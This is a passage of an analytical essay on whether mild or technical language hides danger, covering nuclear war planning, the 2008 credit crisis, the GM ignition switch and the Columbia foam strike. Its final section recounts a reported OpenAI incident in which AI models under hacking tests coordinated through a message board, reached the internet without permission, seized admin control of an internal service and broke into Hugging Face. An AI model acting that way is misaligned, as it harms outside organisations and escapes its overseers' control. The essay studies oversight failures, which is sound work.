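Some strategists did not need euphemisms. Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains a table of possible outcomes, from 2 million to 160 million dead, with the years the economy would take to recover from each. Kahn also asked in the book whether the survivors would envy the dead. *Promise and Power*, Deborah Shapley's biography of Robert McNamara, describes Kahn's idea of a Doomsday Machine, a computer wired to thousands of hydrogen bombs that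 would kill everyone on earth if the Soviet Union did something unacceptable. Kahn thought building one would be a terrible idea. He proposed planning instead for limited nuclear wars, in which the two sides would climb a 44-step "ladder of escalation" while they bargained over how to stop.

Kahn's work shows that a person can speak openly of mass death and still plan for it. It is weaker evidence against Cohn's point about abstraction, because Kahn lists the dead in a table as a column of round numbers and calls the outcomes "tragic but distinguishable".

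Daniel Ellsberg, Kahn's colleague at RAND who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Democracy Now! that the government's own war plan was real, unlike Kahn's hypothetical machine. Ellsberg (2009), in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, recalls learning what the plan would do after he drafted a question for the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the spring of 1961. The White House sent the question in President Kennedy's name, asking how many people in the Soviet Union and China would die if the military carried out its plans for general nuclear war.

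Ellsberg expected the Chiefs to be embarrassed, because Air Force planners had told him that nobody had ever calculated the death toll. Instead, the Chiefs sent a graph within a week. It started at 275 million deaths and rose to 325 million after six months. When he asked about the rest of the world, they predicted roughly 100 million more deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps another 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in neighbouring, mostly neutral countries. Ellsberg put the total at about 600 million.

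Ellsberg writes that the Chiefs were "embarrassed neither by the question nor by their answer". The question and answer were both in plain terms, so euphemism can't explain their composure at that moment. Years of technical talk might have prepared them for it, but Ellsberg had spent years in the same world and was horrified. He knew many of the planners, liked most of them and considered them conscientious, ordinary people.

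Ellsberg's figures may not be exact, because he was writing almost half a century later. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes a declassified report from that June in which the Chiefs predicted 108 million deaths in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. The total, 212 million, is well below even the 275 million at the start of the graph.

All of these figures could also be far too low. Ellsberg cites research by Lynn Eden showing that military planners left deaths from fire out of their estimates because they found fire harder to predict than blast or fallout. He thinks including those deaths would have doubled the total. That omission could have misled officials more than any euphemism, because the number would have been wrong however plainly it was stated.

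### Why the plan killed so many

According to Unredacted, the huge projected death toll followed directly from the planners' procedures. The first unified war plan, SIOP-62, required a 95% chance of destroying any target that directly threatened the United States. If one weapon had an 80% chance of destroying such a target, planners would assign two, which raised the chance to 96% because both would have to fail for the target to survive. In April 1961, the forces on alert alone had 1,706 weapons for 725 aiming points.

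This supports Cohn's argument about what strategists count. Under such a rule, planners could add weapons, and therefore deaths, without deciding to kill more people. The vocabulary fitted the rule, as in a 1957 study that used "bonus" to mean destruction beyond the intended target, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014).

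People did object bluntly. The History News Network describes planning discussions in "anesthetized language". During these, David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked whether the military could spare China if China was not fighting. The general in charge of targeting reportedly hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup replied that a plan that killed millions of Chinese people "when it isn't even their war" was not a good one, but China stayed in the plan.

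President Eisenhower also received plain numbers. In 1958, a secret study estimated that an American attack would kill 71 million people at once and 196 million within 30 days. He thought this was about enough destruction and that there should be no more. According to the National Security Archive, he then ordered the research that led to the war plan SIOP-62, which he later said "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". He approved it anyway. Ellsberg says Eisenhower insisted on a single plan largely to save money.

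In July 1961, Kennedy attended a briefing on a Soviet attack that would kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright. His remark "And we call ourselves the human race" may have followed this briefing. He already knew what the phrase meant when, in September, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing on SIOP-62 (1961) described the plan to him as the "optimum employment of the US atomic delivery forces". McNamara, his defence secretary, was also appalled, but according to beSpacific's *Declassified Histories of U.S. Nuclear War Plans Posted Online*, the first plan revised under him was still massively destructive.

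Blunt moral language may have had more influence in the 1970s. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) quotes a remark that it was "the height of immorality" for a government to have no choice except to kill 80 million people. In 1974, Nixon ordered the military to prepare "limited nuclear employment options". Some officials doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, but his adviser Henry Kissinger dismissed their doubts, according to the National Security Archive. "Limited nuclear war" became one of the phrases that Cohn criticised most. People seem to have wanted limited options partly because they had faced the number of deaths, and the milder term came with those options.

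### Do vivid descriptions lower support for nuclear use?

These records can't show how the same officials would have decided if someone had described the victims more vividly. Experiments with the public provide more direct evidence. Koch and Wells (2019), in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*, asked Americans to choose between nuclear and conventional bombs for an attack on a country that was developing nuclear weapons. The nuclear strike was chosen by 22% of those given no further information and 14% of those who read what both kinds of weapon would do to civilians. The information had a larger effect on whether participants would approve if the president ordered a nuclear strike, with approval falling from 67% to 35%.

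The published version of the study, "Still Taboo?", used a representative sample of Americans. According to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022), the descriptions increased sympathy for the victims but also made people consider how a nuclear war could harm them personally.

Koch and Wells changed both what participants knew and how vividly they imagined it. One participant chose the nuclear strike so that people would not suffer, which suggests the participant believed nuclear weapons kill painlessly. Someone who learns about burns and radiation sickness has a new reason to object, but strategists already know about them. Cohn claims that strategists stop thinking about these facts. To test that, researchers would have to remind experts of what they know and see whether their recommendations change.

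Stating the number of deaths plainly has much less effect. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,957 Americans chose between continuing a ground war against Iran and ending it with a nuclear strike. On average, 31.6% preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6% when it would kill 2 million. Support fell by only four percentage points when the death toll was twenty times as high, which fits the idea of psychic numbing.

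The choice of alternatives mattered more. When people who had seen only the larger strike could also choose the smaller one, total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. One participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Its 100,000 deaths looked better beside the larger strike's 2 million, even though nobody had described them in milder words. An AI developer's managers might likewise accept a risky release more easily if the alternative were even riskier, although no one has tested this.

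Labels can also make people more cautious. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes an experiment in which Americans judged strikes with different weapons and liked nuclear strikes least, even when casualties and the chance of success were the same. A strategist who calls a nuclear bomb a "device" may therefore remove a word that makes people hesitate.

Most of these participants will never advise a president. Logan (2025) argues in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* that the public and national security elites think differently about nuclear weapons, partly because the public knows little about them and rarely considers them. Experts might react less to a vivid description because it would tell them nothing new, or more if it reminded them of something they had stopped picturing.

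### What Cohn's study says about other experts

Cohn's account makes it plausible that intelligent, well-meaning people in other fields could lose sight of victims as they become fluent in specialist language. It also suggests checking whether colleagues at an AI developer take a safety objection seriously when it is made in everyday English, and whether the quantities that staff calculate include people. For example, a score for a model's hacking ability doesn't include the people whose hospital or bank the model could shut down.

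The study cannot establish how common or large this change is, or whether words cause it. Larkin still lists it as an open question whether sanitised language might make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons. Any effect could also differ at AI developers. Cohn's analysts planned for a war that never came, so they never had to compare "collateral damage" with actual deaths. AI developers receive reports of real harm from products that more than a billion people use, and some of their staff talk openly about human extinction. But many of the people Cohn met only advised the government, while an AI developer's staff build the system and their own managers decide whether to release it. If the language does affect their judgement, it can influence decisions more directly.

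A company could study this by asking new employees to assess the same incidents in their first week and again a year later. If they mentioned the injured people less often the second time, that would fit Cohn's experience. To find out whether the vocabulary caused the change, the company would also need a comparison group that did the same work but wrote its reports in plain words.

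## Did the language of finance hide the risks before 2008?

In 2007 and 2008, banks lost huge sums on investments they had described as almost free of risk. The International Monetary Fund estimated the total losses at $1.4 trillion, according to *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011). The largest single category, $290 billion, came from a product that many people outside finance had never heard of. Unlike the nuclear war that Cohn's strategists planned for, this disaster happened, so researchers could compare the bankers' terms with the outcome and interview people who had used them.

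### Home loans in layers

A bank that lends money for a house may wait 30 years to get it all back. To recover the money sooner, it can bundle the loan with many others and sell investors the right to the borrowers' payments. Bankers divide each bundle into layers, called tranches. Investors in the bottom layer bear the first losses when borrowers stop paying, and receive the most interest in return. Investors in the top layer lose money only after losses have wiped out every layer below. Rating agencies, which grade how safe a debt is, usually gave the top layers their best grade, AAA.

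Bankers then bought layers from many of these bundles, put them into a new bundle and divided that into layers too. This product, a type of collateralised debt obligation (CDO), was behind the $290 billion.

The safety of a CDO's top layer depended on whether the assets inside the CDO would fail together. Suppose a CDO contains 100 layers from other bundles, each with a 5% chance of becoming worthless, and its own top layer loses money only if more than 20 of them fail. The chance of that loss is about 1 in 50 million if the 100 layers fail independently, but 1 in 20 if they all fail together or not at all.

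MacKenzie explains in *Safer than Safe* that the term "super-senior" came from the American bank J.P. Morgan. In 1997 the bank wanted to shed the risk on $9.7 billion of loans to 307 companies. Outside investors agreed to cover $700 million of losses, and the safer part of their investment was rated AAA. The remaining $9 billion of risk ranked above even the AAA part, so J.P. Morgan's team called it super-senior. The insurer AIG covered it for 0.02% a year, or $1.8 million.

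In banking, "senior" debt is repaid first, so "super-senior" describes an investor's place in the queue for repayment. Investors at the front can still lose money if too little comes in to repay them, but the word sounds like a promise that they won't.

### Bankers who did not mention borrowers

Gillian Tett, a journalist at the *Financial Times*, went to a conference of these bankers in Nice in the spring of 2005. She had a doctorate in social anthropology and had done fieldwork in Soviet Tajikistan. The speakers' terms, such as "Gaussian copula" and "delta hedging", baffled her, but the event reminded her of a Tajik wedding, where people renew their ties and celebrate a shared view of the world. The bankers shared the view that one could discuss money in mathematical terms "without any reference to tangible human beings".

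Tett's book *Fool's Gold* (2009) tells the story of the J.P. Morgan team, drawing on interviews with its members. In the review *The Tragedy of Getting What You Want*, Shalizi strongly recommends the book but warns that Tett clearly sympathises with these informants. Tett also wrote after the crash, when a conference without borrowers looked more ominous than it might have in 2005.

Losing sight of the borrowers was a practical problem as well as a moral one, because home buyers were also the source of the risk, unlike the potential victims whom Cohn's strategists stopped picturing. According to MacKenzie, a broker who knew that a loan would be sold on needed to care about only a dozen or so numbers, such as the borrower's credit score. A small industry helped people raise that score artificially. A person with a poor record paid $1,000 to $2,000 to become an authorised user of a reliable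 stranger's credit card, and their score rose within one to three months. An analyst who saw only the score would not have known. In the terms of *Abstracted Away*, the score was an ungrounded abstraction because it left out details that the analyst needed, and giving it a blunter name would not have supplied them.

Jargon can also keep outsiders away. In *Silos and silences*, Tett (2010) argues that complex credit seemed too technical to interest journalists and politicians, and that knowledge of it was so fragmented that neither insiders nor outsiders could easily see the whole. In *The Silo Effect*, Tett (2015) describes the same fragmentation among regulators and central banks, and writes of "tunnel vision and tribalism" almost everywhere she looked. Unlike distancing, which numbs people who use the jargon, this effect stops people who never learn it from asking questions.

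### Two groups of analysts and one product

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied how people in the market worked out what these products were worth. He did 87 interviews with 77 people, including traders, mathematical modellers and rating-agency staff, 29 of them before the crisis. Memories can be unreliable, especially after a disaster, so he compared them with the trade press, textbooks and the agencies' own technical reports. He found many interviewees through earlier ones, so they were not a representative sample.

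He found that specialists in mortgage bundles and specialists in CDOs assessed risk differently. The American market for mortgage bundles had grown up around government-backed agencies that protected investors if borrowers defaulted, so its specialists worried mainly that borrowers would repay early, which ended the investors' interest payments. CDO specialists worried about default and built mathematical models of how often companies would default together.

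When bankers began putting mortgage layers into CDOs, each of the three main rating agencies divided the work between its two existing groups. The mortgage group graded the layers. The CDO group accepted those grades and analysed the new bundle much as it would a bundle of company loans. MacKenzie calls the product "a kind of epistemic orphan" because it was in nobody's area of expertise.

The agency Standard & Poor's initially assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities, on a scale where 1 means they move in perfect step. It used the same figure for companies in a single industry. One specialist told MacKenzie that even 0.5 would have made many of the CDOs built from these securities much less attractive, perhaps even unprofitable. An auditor discovered how low 0.3 was when he accidentally checked the statistics for one mortgage security against the loan data for another and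 almost everything matched. Each security contained loans from all over the country, which made it look well diversified but also made the securities nearly identical to one another.

Vocabulary played only a small part in hiding the risks. A grade such as AAA let the CDO group use the mortgage group's conclusion without re-examining the loans, but a grade called "1" would have done the same. The division of labour between the two groups mattered more. AI developers could have a similar problem if one team tests a model and passes only the word "low" to the people who decide whether to release it.

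The term "super-senior" did not stop the J.P. Morgan team that invented it from doubting whether to apply the structure to mortgages. When a German bank asked for such a deal in 1999, some members objected that the loans were "way too correlated". The team went ahead with a cautious version, and J.P. Morgan built only one more large CDO of this kind and a few smaller ones.

### Value at risk

The Swiss bank UBS made the opposite choice and held about $50 billion of super-senior CDO layers before the crisis. It later wrote them down by about $21.7 billion, roughly half of its $42.8 billion in total write-downs, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). UBS relied heavily on a measure called value at risk, or VaR.

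Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 99 days in 100. Suppose two portfolios each have a value at risk of $10 million, but on the remaining day the first loses $12 million and the second loses $1 billion. The measure is the same for both because it marks where the worst losses begin and leaves out how large they are. Similarly, two models can have the same relative uplift even though they would cause very different numbers of deaths.

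A trader can build something like the second portfolio by selling guarantees against default. The trader collects a fee almost every day and takes a very large loss on the rare day when the borrower defaults. AIG's guarantees on super-senior layers worked this way.

UBS could also have reported the average loss on the worst days, but it would have had to estimate that from past prices, which contained no crash of this size. The bank ran stress tests, which estimate what would happen in a crisis, but it based them on historical statistics, and its staff had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

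The bank's senior managers did not see the super-senior holdings in their key risk reports. Staff regarded the holdings as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to the bank's total value at risk, partly because the AAA grade implied that their price would barely move. The reports also left out any investment that the bank considered hedged, or insured against loss. Some of these hedges covered losses on only the first 2% to 4% of an investment's value. On a $1 billion investment, a 4% hedge would cover $40 million, but the report would leave out the whole investment, including the $960 million that was not covered.

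Some people at UBS did describe the risks plainly. Its research analysts gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" But according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer, and the trading teams were asking for higher risk limits in 2007. The bank's internal auditors had also told a risk committee that the top layers of a CDO could lose their protection suddenly, unlike other AAA debt. The committee asked for a detailed analysis of the bank's own holdings, but it was ready only after the crisis had begun.

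### Rajan's warning

In August 2005, central bankers and economists met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to honor Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist at the International Monetary Fund, argued there that changes in finance might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown" (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*). He explained how managers could profit by taking rare but severe risks that their investors could not see, using the sale of default guarantees as his example.

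Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied the same morning. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), he called the paper stimulating but thought that the new financial products had made the system more resilient, noting that the large falls in share prices and the rise in defaults between 2001 and 2003 had not cut off lending. He also argued that most investment managers worked for institutions that cared about their long-term reputation and would design pay accordingly. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of the speech "slightly Luddite" (Business Standard's *India envy*). Rajan later said he had felt like an early Christian among "half-starved lions" (Outlook India's *A Pre-Fab Earthquake*).

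The speech was an imperfect test of plain language, because Rajan also used terms such as "procyclicality" and hedged his main claim. A listener could accept that a meltdown had a "still small" probability and see no reason to act. But Kohn answered the argument point by point, so he had clearly understood it. He rejected it because he had a different theory of how markets behave, supported by two decades of fairly stable growth.

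In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2020), Rajan said that he had not seen anything the others hadn't, but that they were confident someone would take care of the problem. Over coffee after his talk, two people from private firms told two central bankers, "You guys have to stop us," and the central bankers replied that the firms could handle it. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009), he said that the audience also trusted the Federal Reserve to clean up after a crash, as it had after technology shares fell. He admitted that he had not expected a crisis as bad as the one that came.

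Rajan's audience disagreed with him, which is harder to resolve with plain words than a misunderstanding. To change their minds, he would probably have needed evidence that the next shock would differ from the last one, and the best evidence wasn't available until the crisis.

### Pay, fees, debt and rules

Rajan blamed incentives. An investment manager's income rose steeply after good results and fell less after bad ones, so a manager who sold guarantees could look brilliant for years and keep the bonuses when the losses came. This incentive would exist whatever the guarantee was called. It could also silence people who saw the danger. In late 2006 or early 2007, Rajan asked a group of risk managers whether they were worried, and nobody answered. One told him afterwards that anybody who was worried had been fired. Better vocabulary would not solve that problem, though the evidence for it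 here is a single remark that Rajan recalled more than a decade later.

The Swiss regulator, however, found no evidence that UBS managers had consciously taken incalculable risks just to earn a higher bonus. They seem to have believed that the bank was safe, since they added to its super-senior holdings in the second quarter of 2007. But pay can influence people without their knowing it. UBS admitted that it had emphasized growth too much, particularly in its pay systems and performance targets, according to *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*. A trader who earns more by accepting the word "super-senior" has little reason to examine it, so pay and language may have combined to hide the risks.

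Critics of the rating agencies point out that the firms that created the securities also paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. MacKenzie thinks it is very hard to tell how much of the failure was calculated wrongdoing and how much came from habits and organisation. Standard & Poor's choice of correlation figure counts against a purely cynical explanation. Its own statistics suggested a correlation below 0.3, and a lower figure would have pleased its customers more. The agency kept 0.3, which was still far too low, because it expected correlation to rise in bad times.

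Debt made the losses much more dangerous. If a bank has borrowed $97 of every $100 it invests, a fall of just over 3% in the value of its investments leaves it owing more than it owns. Much of the borrowing was also short-term, so frightened lenders could stop renewing it within days. Rajan compared this to a run on a bank.

Weak rules allowed the debt to build up, and in those rules a label, the credit rating, did influence decisions directly. Regulators let banks hold much less capital against losses on highly rated investments. More than 100 American federal laws referred to ratings, and in one survey 74% of American fund managers said they could not buy anything rated below a set minimum. Bankers could therefore make money by turning mediocre loans into highly rated investments. Ratings worked through formal rules, much as a capability threshold does at an AI developer, so they could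 influence decisions even if nobody found them reassuring.

Pay, debt and rules explain more than language does, because they gave banks reasons to buy risky products whatever those products were called. Language and routine may help to explain why so few people inside the banks objected, but this is hard to test because no known bank held the same products under the same incentives and described them bluntly.

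### What a measure's name adds

Renaming value at risk would not change what it leaves out. Under any other name, two portfolios with very different losses on their worst days could still have had the same figure, and UBS's super-senior holdings would still have been missing from the reports.

The name "value at risk" can also mislead, because in ordinary English it means everything one could lose. A director who hears that the value at risk is $10 million may conclude that the bank can't lose more, when the figure means that the bank expects to lose more on two or three days a year. If the report called the same figure "the loss we expect to exceed two or three times a year", the obvious next question would be by how much. Experiments on how risk estimates are presented make this effect plausible. A bank could test it by giving directors the same report under each name and counting how many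 ask that question.

The grade "AAA" led to a different error. Investors knew it as the grade of the safest governments and companies, but the rating agencies also gave it to the top layers of CDOs. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that UBS had been wrong to equate the two kinds of AAA debt, because a CDO's lower layers can disappear quickly in a falling market and leave the top one exposed. A separate grade for CDOs would have reminded buyers of the difference and forced regulators and investment funds to decide whether their rules for AAA debt should apply to CDOs.

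## Have mild labels delayed action on known dangers?

AAA ratings influenced banks partly because regulators had attached rules to them. Engineering organisations also attach rules to the categories staff use when reporting faults, and these rules determine who examines a fault and how quickly. If staff choose too mild a category, an organisation can know about a dangerous fault for years without anyone having to fix it.

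Investigators have examined three cases in which staff saw warning signs and carried on: an ignition switch at General Motors, insulating foam on the space shuttle Columbia, and AI models at OpenAI that broke into another company's computers. In each case, it is hard to tell whether a mild label caused the delay. Staff may have believed the danger was small, in which case they would have waited no matter what they called it.

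### General Motors and "customer convenience"

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position and stop the engine in traffic. The airbags might then fail to inflate in a crash. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM acknowledged more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) gives a later toll of 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

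A Cobalt stalled in this way on GM's test track in 2004, but GM did not recall the cars until 2014. Its board then asked Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*.

Staff entered the first Cobalt complaint in GM's tracking system as a non-safety issue. Valukas, as quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), explained that GM employees generally did not consider a stall in a moving car dangerous because they thought the driver could still steer to the side of the road. They called it a matter of "customer convenience". Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes the definition of that term in Valukas's report as "something annoying but not particularly problematic".

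*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes the committees GM used to consider changes to cars already in production. Because GM had labelled the switch fault a convenience issue, staff could weigh each proposed fix against its cost. In March 2005 they closed the complaint without fixing the switch, because none of the proposals made "an acceptable business case". Valukas concluded that cost would not have mattered if they had classed the fault correctly.

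Mild wording does not seem to have caused the employees' mistake by distancing them from the danger. Joseph Taylor, a quality manager on the Cobalt, had one of the cars stall while he was driving it and still considered stalling a convenience issue, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. He did not need a blunter word to imagine what a stall was like. People inside GM also called the part "the switch from hell", but no procedure depended on the nickname.

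GM deliberately avoided at least one blunt word. In December 2005 it sent dealers a bulletin advising customers to remove heavy items from their key rings. The employee who drafted it told Valukas that "stall" was a "hot" word, which GM generally kept out of bulletins because it might suggest the cars needed a recall. The bulletin did not contain the word, so a dealer whose customer complained of stalling could easily have missed it.

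Staff did not realise that turning off the ignition also disabled the airbags, which is a strong rival explanation for the delay. One committee included engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that someone would notice when a fault in one system affected another, but nobody made this connection. If they had, they would probably have changed the label themselves. On this explanation, the label resulted from their ignorance, but it also made that ignorance harder to correct because a problem labelled as a convenience issue received less scrutiny.

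The label also explains the early delay better than the later delay. GM's switch engineer approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number, and it went into later cars. GM's investigators then spent years trying to work out why only the older cars stalled, but never compared the two switches. By then they were investigating airbags that had failed in fatal crashes, so they had little reason to think of the problem as an inconvenience.

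Once GM finally labelled the problem a safety defect, it acted quickly. By law, a carmaker must notify the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within five working days of deciding that a defect affects safety. According to remarks by NHTSA (2014), a GM team met on 17 December 2013 and did not agree to report the defect. It met again on 31 January and agreed, and GM notified the regulator on 7 February, exactly five working days later. This would be a nearly ideal test of a label's influence if the facts had not changed too. In 2013, an engineer working for a victim's family had compared the switches and shown that GM had altered the part.

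Valukas was not fully independent of GM. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that he chaired GM's outside law firm and that GM's chief executive and board hired him. A company in trouble has reason to prefer a finding that junior staff misclassified a fault over a finding that senior staff hid it. But GM admitted to the regulator that it had broken the law by reporting the defect late, and it paid a $35 million penalty.

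### The words GM told engineers to avoid

NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the settlement in which GM made that admission, includes slides from a training session in January 2008. They warn engineers against "judgment words". Some are colourful, such as "deathtrap", "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus". Others are ordinary, including "dangerous", "serious", "defect" and "safety". The slides also suggest replacements:

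| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Bad | Below specification |
| Failed | What happened, such as "visible crack 25mm long" |

The last replacement is better than the original, because an engineer can do more with the length of a crack than with "failed". Another of the slides' examples for "failed" is not mild either, because it describes a part that caught fire and gives the height of the flame. But "issue" is less informative than "problem", and "has potential safety implications" weakens a claim that something is unsafe to a claim that it might be.

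The slides also contrast helpful and unhelpful comments from employees who drove company cars. One helpful comment describes windscreen wipers that ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for several minutes. An unhelpful one reads, "My family refuses to ride in the vehicle now". GM was right that the second comment gives an engineer nothing to repair, but it does show how serious the fault seemed to the driver. A good report would describe the fault and how serious it seemed, because someone sorting through thousands of comments needs to know both.

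GM's motive seems to have been partly legal. The slides quote memos by employees of other carmakers, including one that lawyers had used at a trial, and advise writers to imagine their words in a major newspaper. Another slide warns that companies end up recalling cars when staff fail to recognise the "buds of problems", although "problem" is on the list of words to avoid.

The two most important words on the list are "safety" and "defect", because a carmaker's duty to notify the regulator depends on whether a defect affects safety. Leaving the words out of an email could prevent the people who decide on recalls from noticing a report, even though the duty still applies.

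The slides show that a large company taught its staff to write about danger mildly, but there is no evidence that they delayed the switch recall in particular. GM used them nearly three years after staff had closed the Cobalt complaint, in a session for interior trim engineers. NHTSA criticised the slides for discouraging words that it considered essential, and GM agreed to disavow the slides in future training.

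### Columbia and the "turnaround issue"

About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The foam weighed less than a kilogram, but the shuttle was travelling so fast that the impact made a hole in the wing's heat shield. Hot gas entered through the hole when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

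In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA had known about falling foam for two decades. The shuttle's original specifications did not allow any debris from the tank to hit the orbiter. But foam fell on more than 80% of the flights for which the board had pictures, and the shuttles kept returning safely. Technicians repaired the damaged tiles between flights, a period NASA called "turnaround", so managers came to regard foam as a maintenance issue.

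The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 shuttle disaster. Engineers find that a part does not behave as its design requires. They analyse the problem, judge the risk acceptable and fly again. When the flight succeeds, they take that as evidence that they were right, and the next, slightly larger deviation seems normal too. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or hiding anything.

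The shuttle's earlier safe returns were some evidence that foam loss was harmless, but not strong evidence. Investigators found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on six earlier flights. If each loss had a 1 in 5 chance of destroying the shuttle, all six flights would still have ended safely about a quarter of the time, so their safe returns cannot rule out a large risk.

NASA had abstract labels for the result of this reasoning. A problem was "in-family" if staff had seen, analysed and understood it before, and "out-of-family" if it fell outside their experience. Engineers need some such distinction to decide what to investigate first, but foam could become familiar without anyone understanding it.

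In October 2002, three months before the Columbia accident, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the shuttle Atlantis's booster rockets. NASA had usually classed such losses as "in-flight anomalies", which staff normally had to resolve or formally accept before the next launch. This time, managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause, and the deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight. The shuttles kept flying in the meantime. The milder category gave NASA more time, whether or not it changed how anyone viewed the danger from foam.

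During Columbia's flight, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing. The US military might have been able to take them from the ground or from space. The engineers had to show that the pictures were a "mandatory" requirement, but they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. At a meeting on 24 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, called the foam strike "more of a turnaround issue". A turnaround issue required inspection after landing, so nobody had to act while the crew was in orbit.

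A slide in the engineers' analysis also made the danger hard to see. According to its title, test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the method tended to overestimate damage. A manager who read the title and skipped the last line would have been reassured. That line listed the volume of the foam ramp on the tank as 1,920 cubic inches and the volume of the test pieces as 3 cubic inches, so the engineers were applying the method to something up to 640 times larger than anything they had tested.

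NASA staff used both blunt words and the harsher label, "out-of-family", about the foam strike on Columbia, but neither was enough. Under NASA's rules, the contractors' use of that label should have led to a special investigating team with clear authority, but managers never gave the engineers that status. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, wrote in an email that the argument for flying after the October foam loss "was lousy then and still is", so the official reassurance had not misled her. According to the accident investigation board, she was already focused on what the foam meant for the next launch.

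Ham also told colleagues that there was not much they could do about any damage. This belief would discourage a manager from asking for pictures, whatever the strike was called. The board concluded that a rescue by Atlantis would have been risky but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough. It also blamed pressure to stay on schedule in building the International Space Station. Many at NASA could not imagine that light foam would break the wing's hard edge until investigators fired some at a test panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres wide.

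### OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion

The third case is much more recent, and OpenAI, the company involved, wrote most of the published record. It released its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August 2026, along with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both describe how AI models got out of the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

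OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw a model using an improvised message board, where models could leave each other notes, and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's accounts don't include what the team called this or whom it told.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test and found that the models taking the test were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping it "was not required".

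Late on 4 July, the models' heavy activity knocked out an internal service that supplied them with software. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service, and they opened a security incident. They took it offline, revoked the models' credentials and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on 7 July.

The models were back on the internet by 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice. When Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July, 23 days after the advice not to stop the test, it realised that its own models were probably responsible.

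Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely agrees. Its technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter account says they "should have", which admits a fault rather than just describing a possibility.

### Did "reward hacking", "outage" or "security issue" slow the response?

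Reward hacking means that a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI calls it "a common problem in training and evaluations" and describes fighting it as a constant effort. The category is broad enough to include both the Hugging Face intrusion and one of OpenAI's own examples, a program that played a boat-racing game by circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race.

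Such a label could make staff less alert. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 reward hacks are harmless shortcuts, such as looking up an answer. Staff who patch them all day will reasonably treat the next one as routine, even when it is the harmful one, because it has the same label. This would be normalisation of deviance, with the term "reward hacking" making a danger seem normal, as "in-family" did at NASA.

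However, the published record does not show that it happened. OpenAI used the term in August to explain the models' behaviour, and neither account shows staff using it in May or June to justify carrying on. OpenAI also learned only from later reviews that cheating had increased during the models' training, so staff could not have become used to the increase before then.

The label "outage" probably sped up the response. Responders might not have looked at the service without the breakdown of 4 July. They could have treated it only as an outage and restarted the service without investigating further, but within a day they had reclassified it as a security incident.

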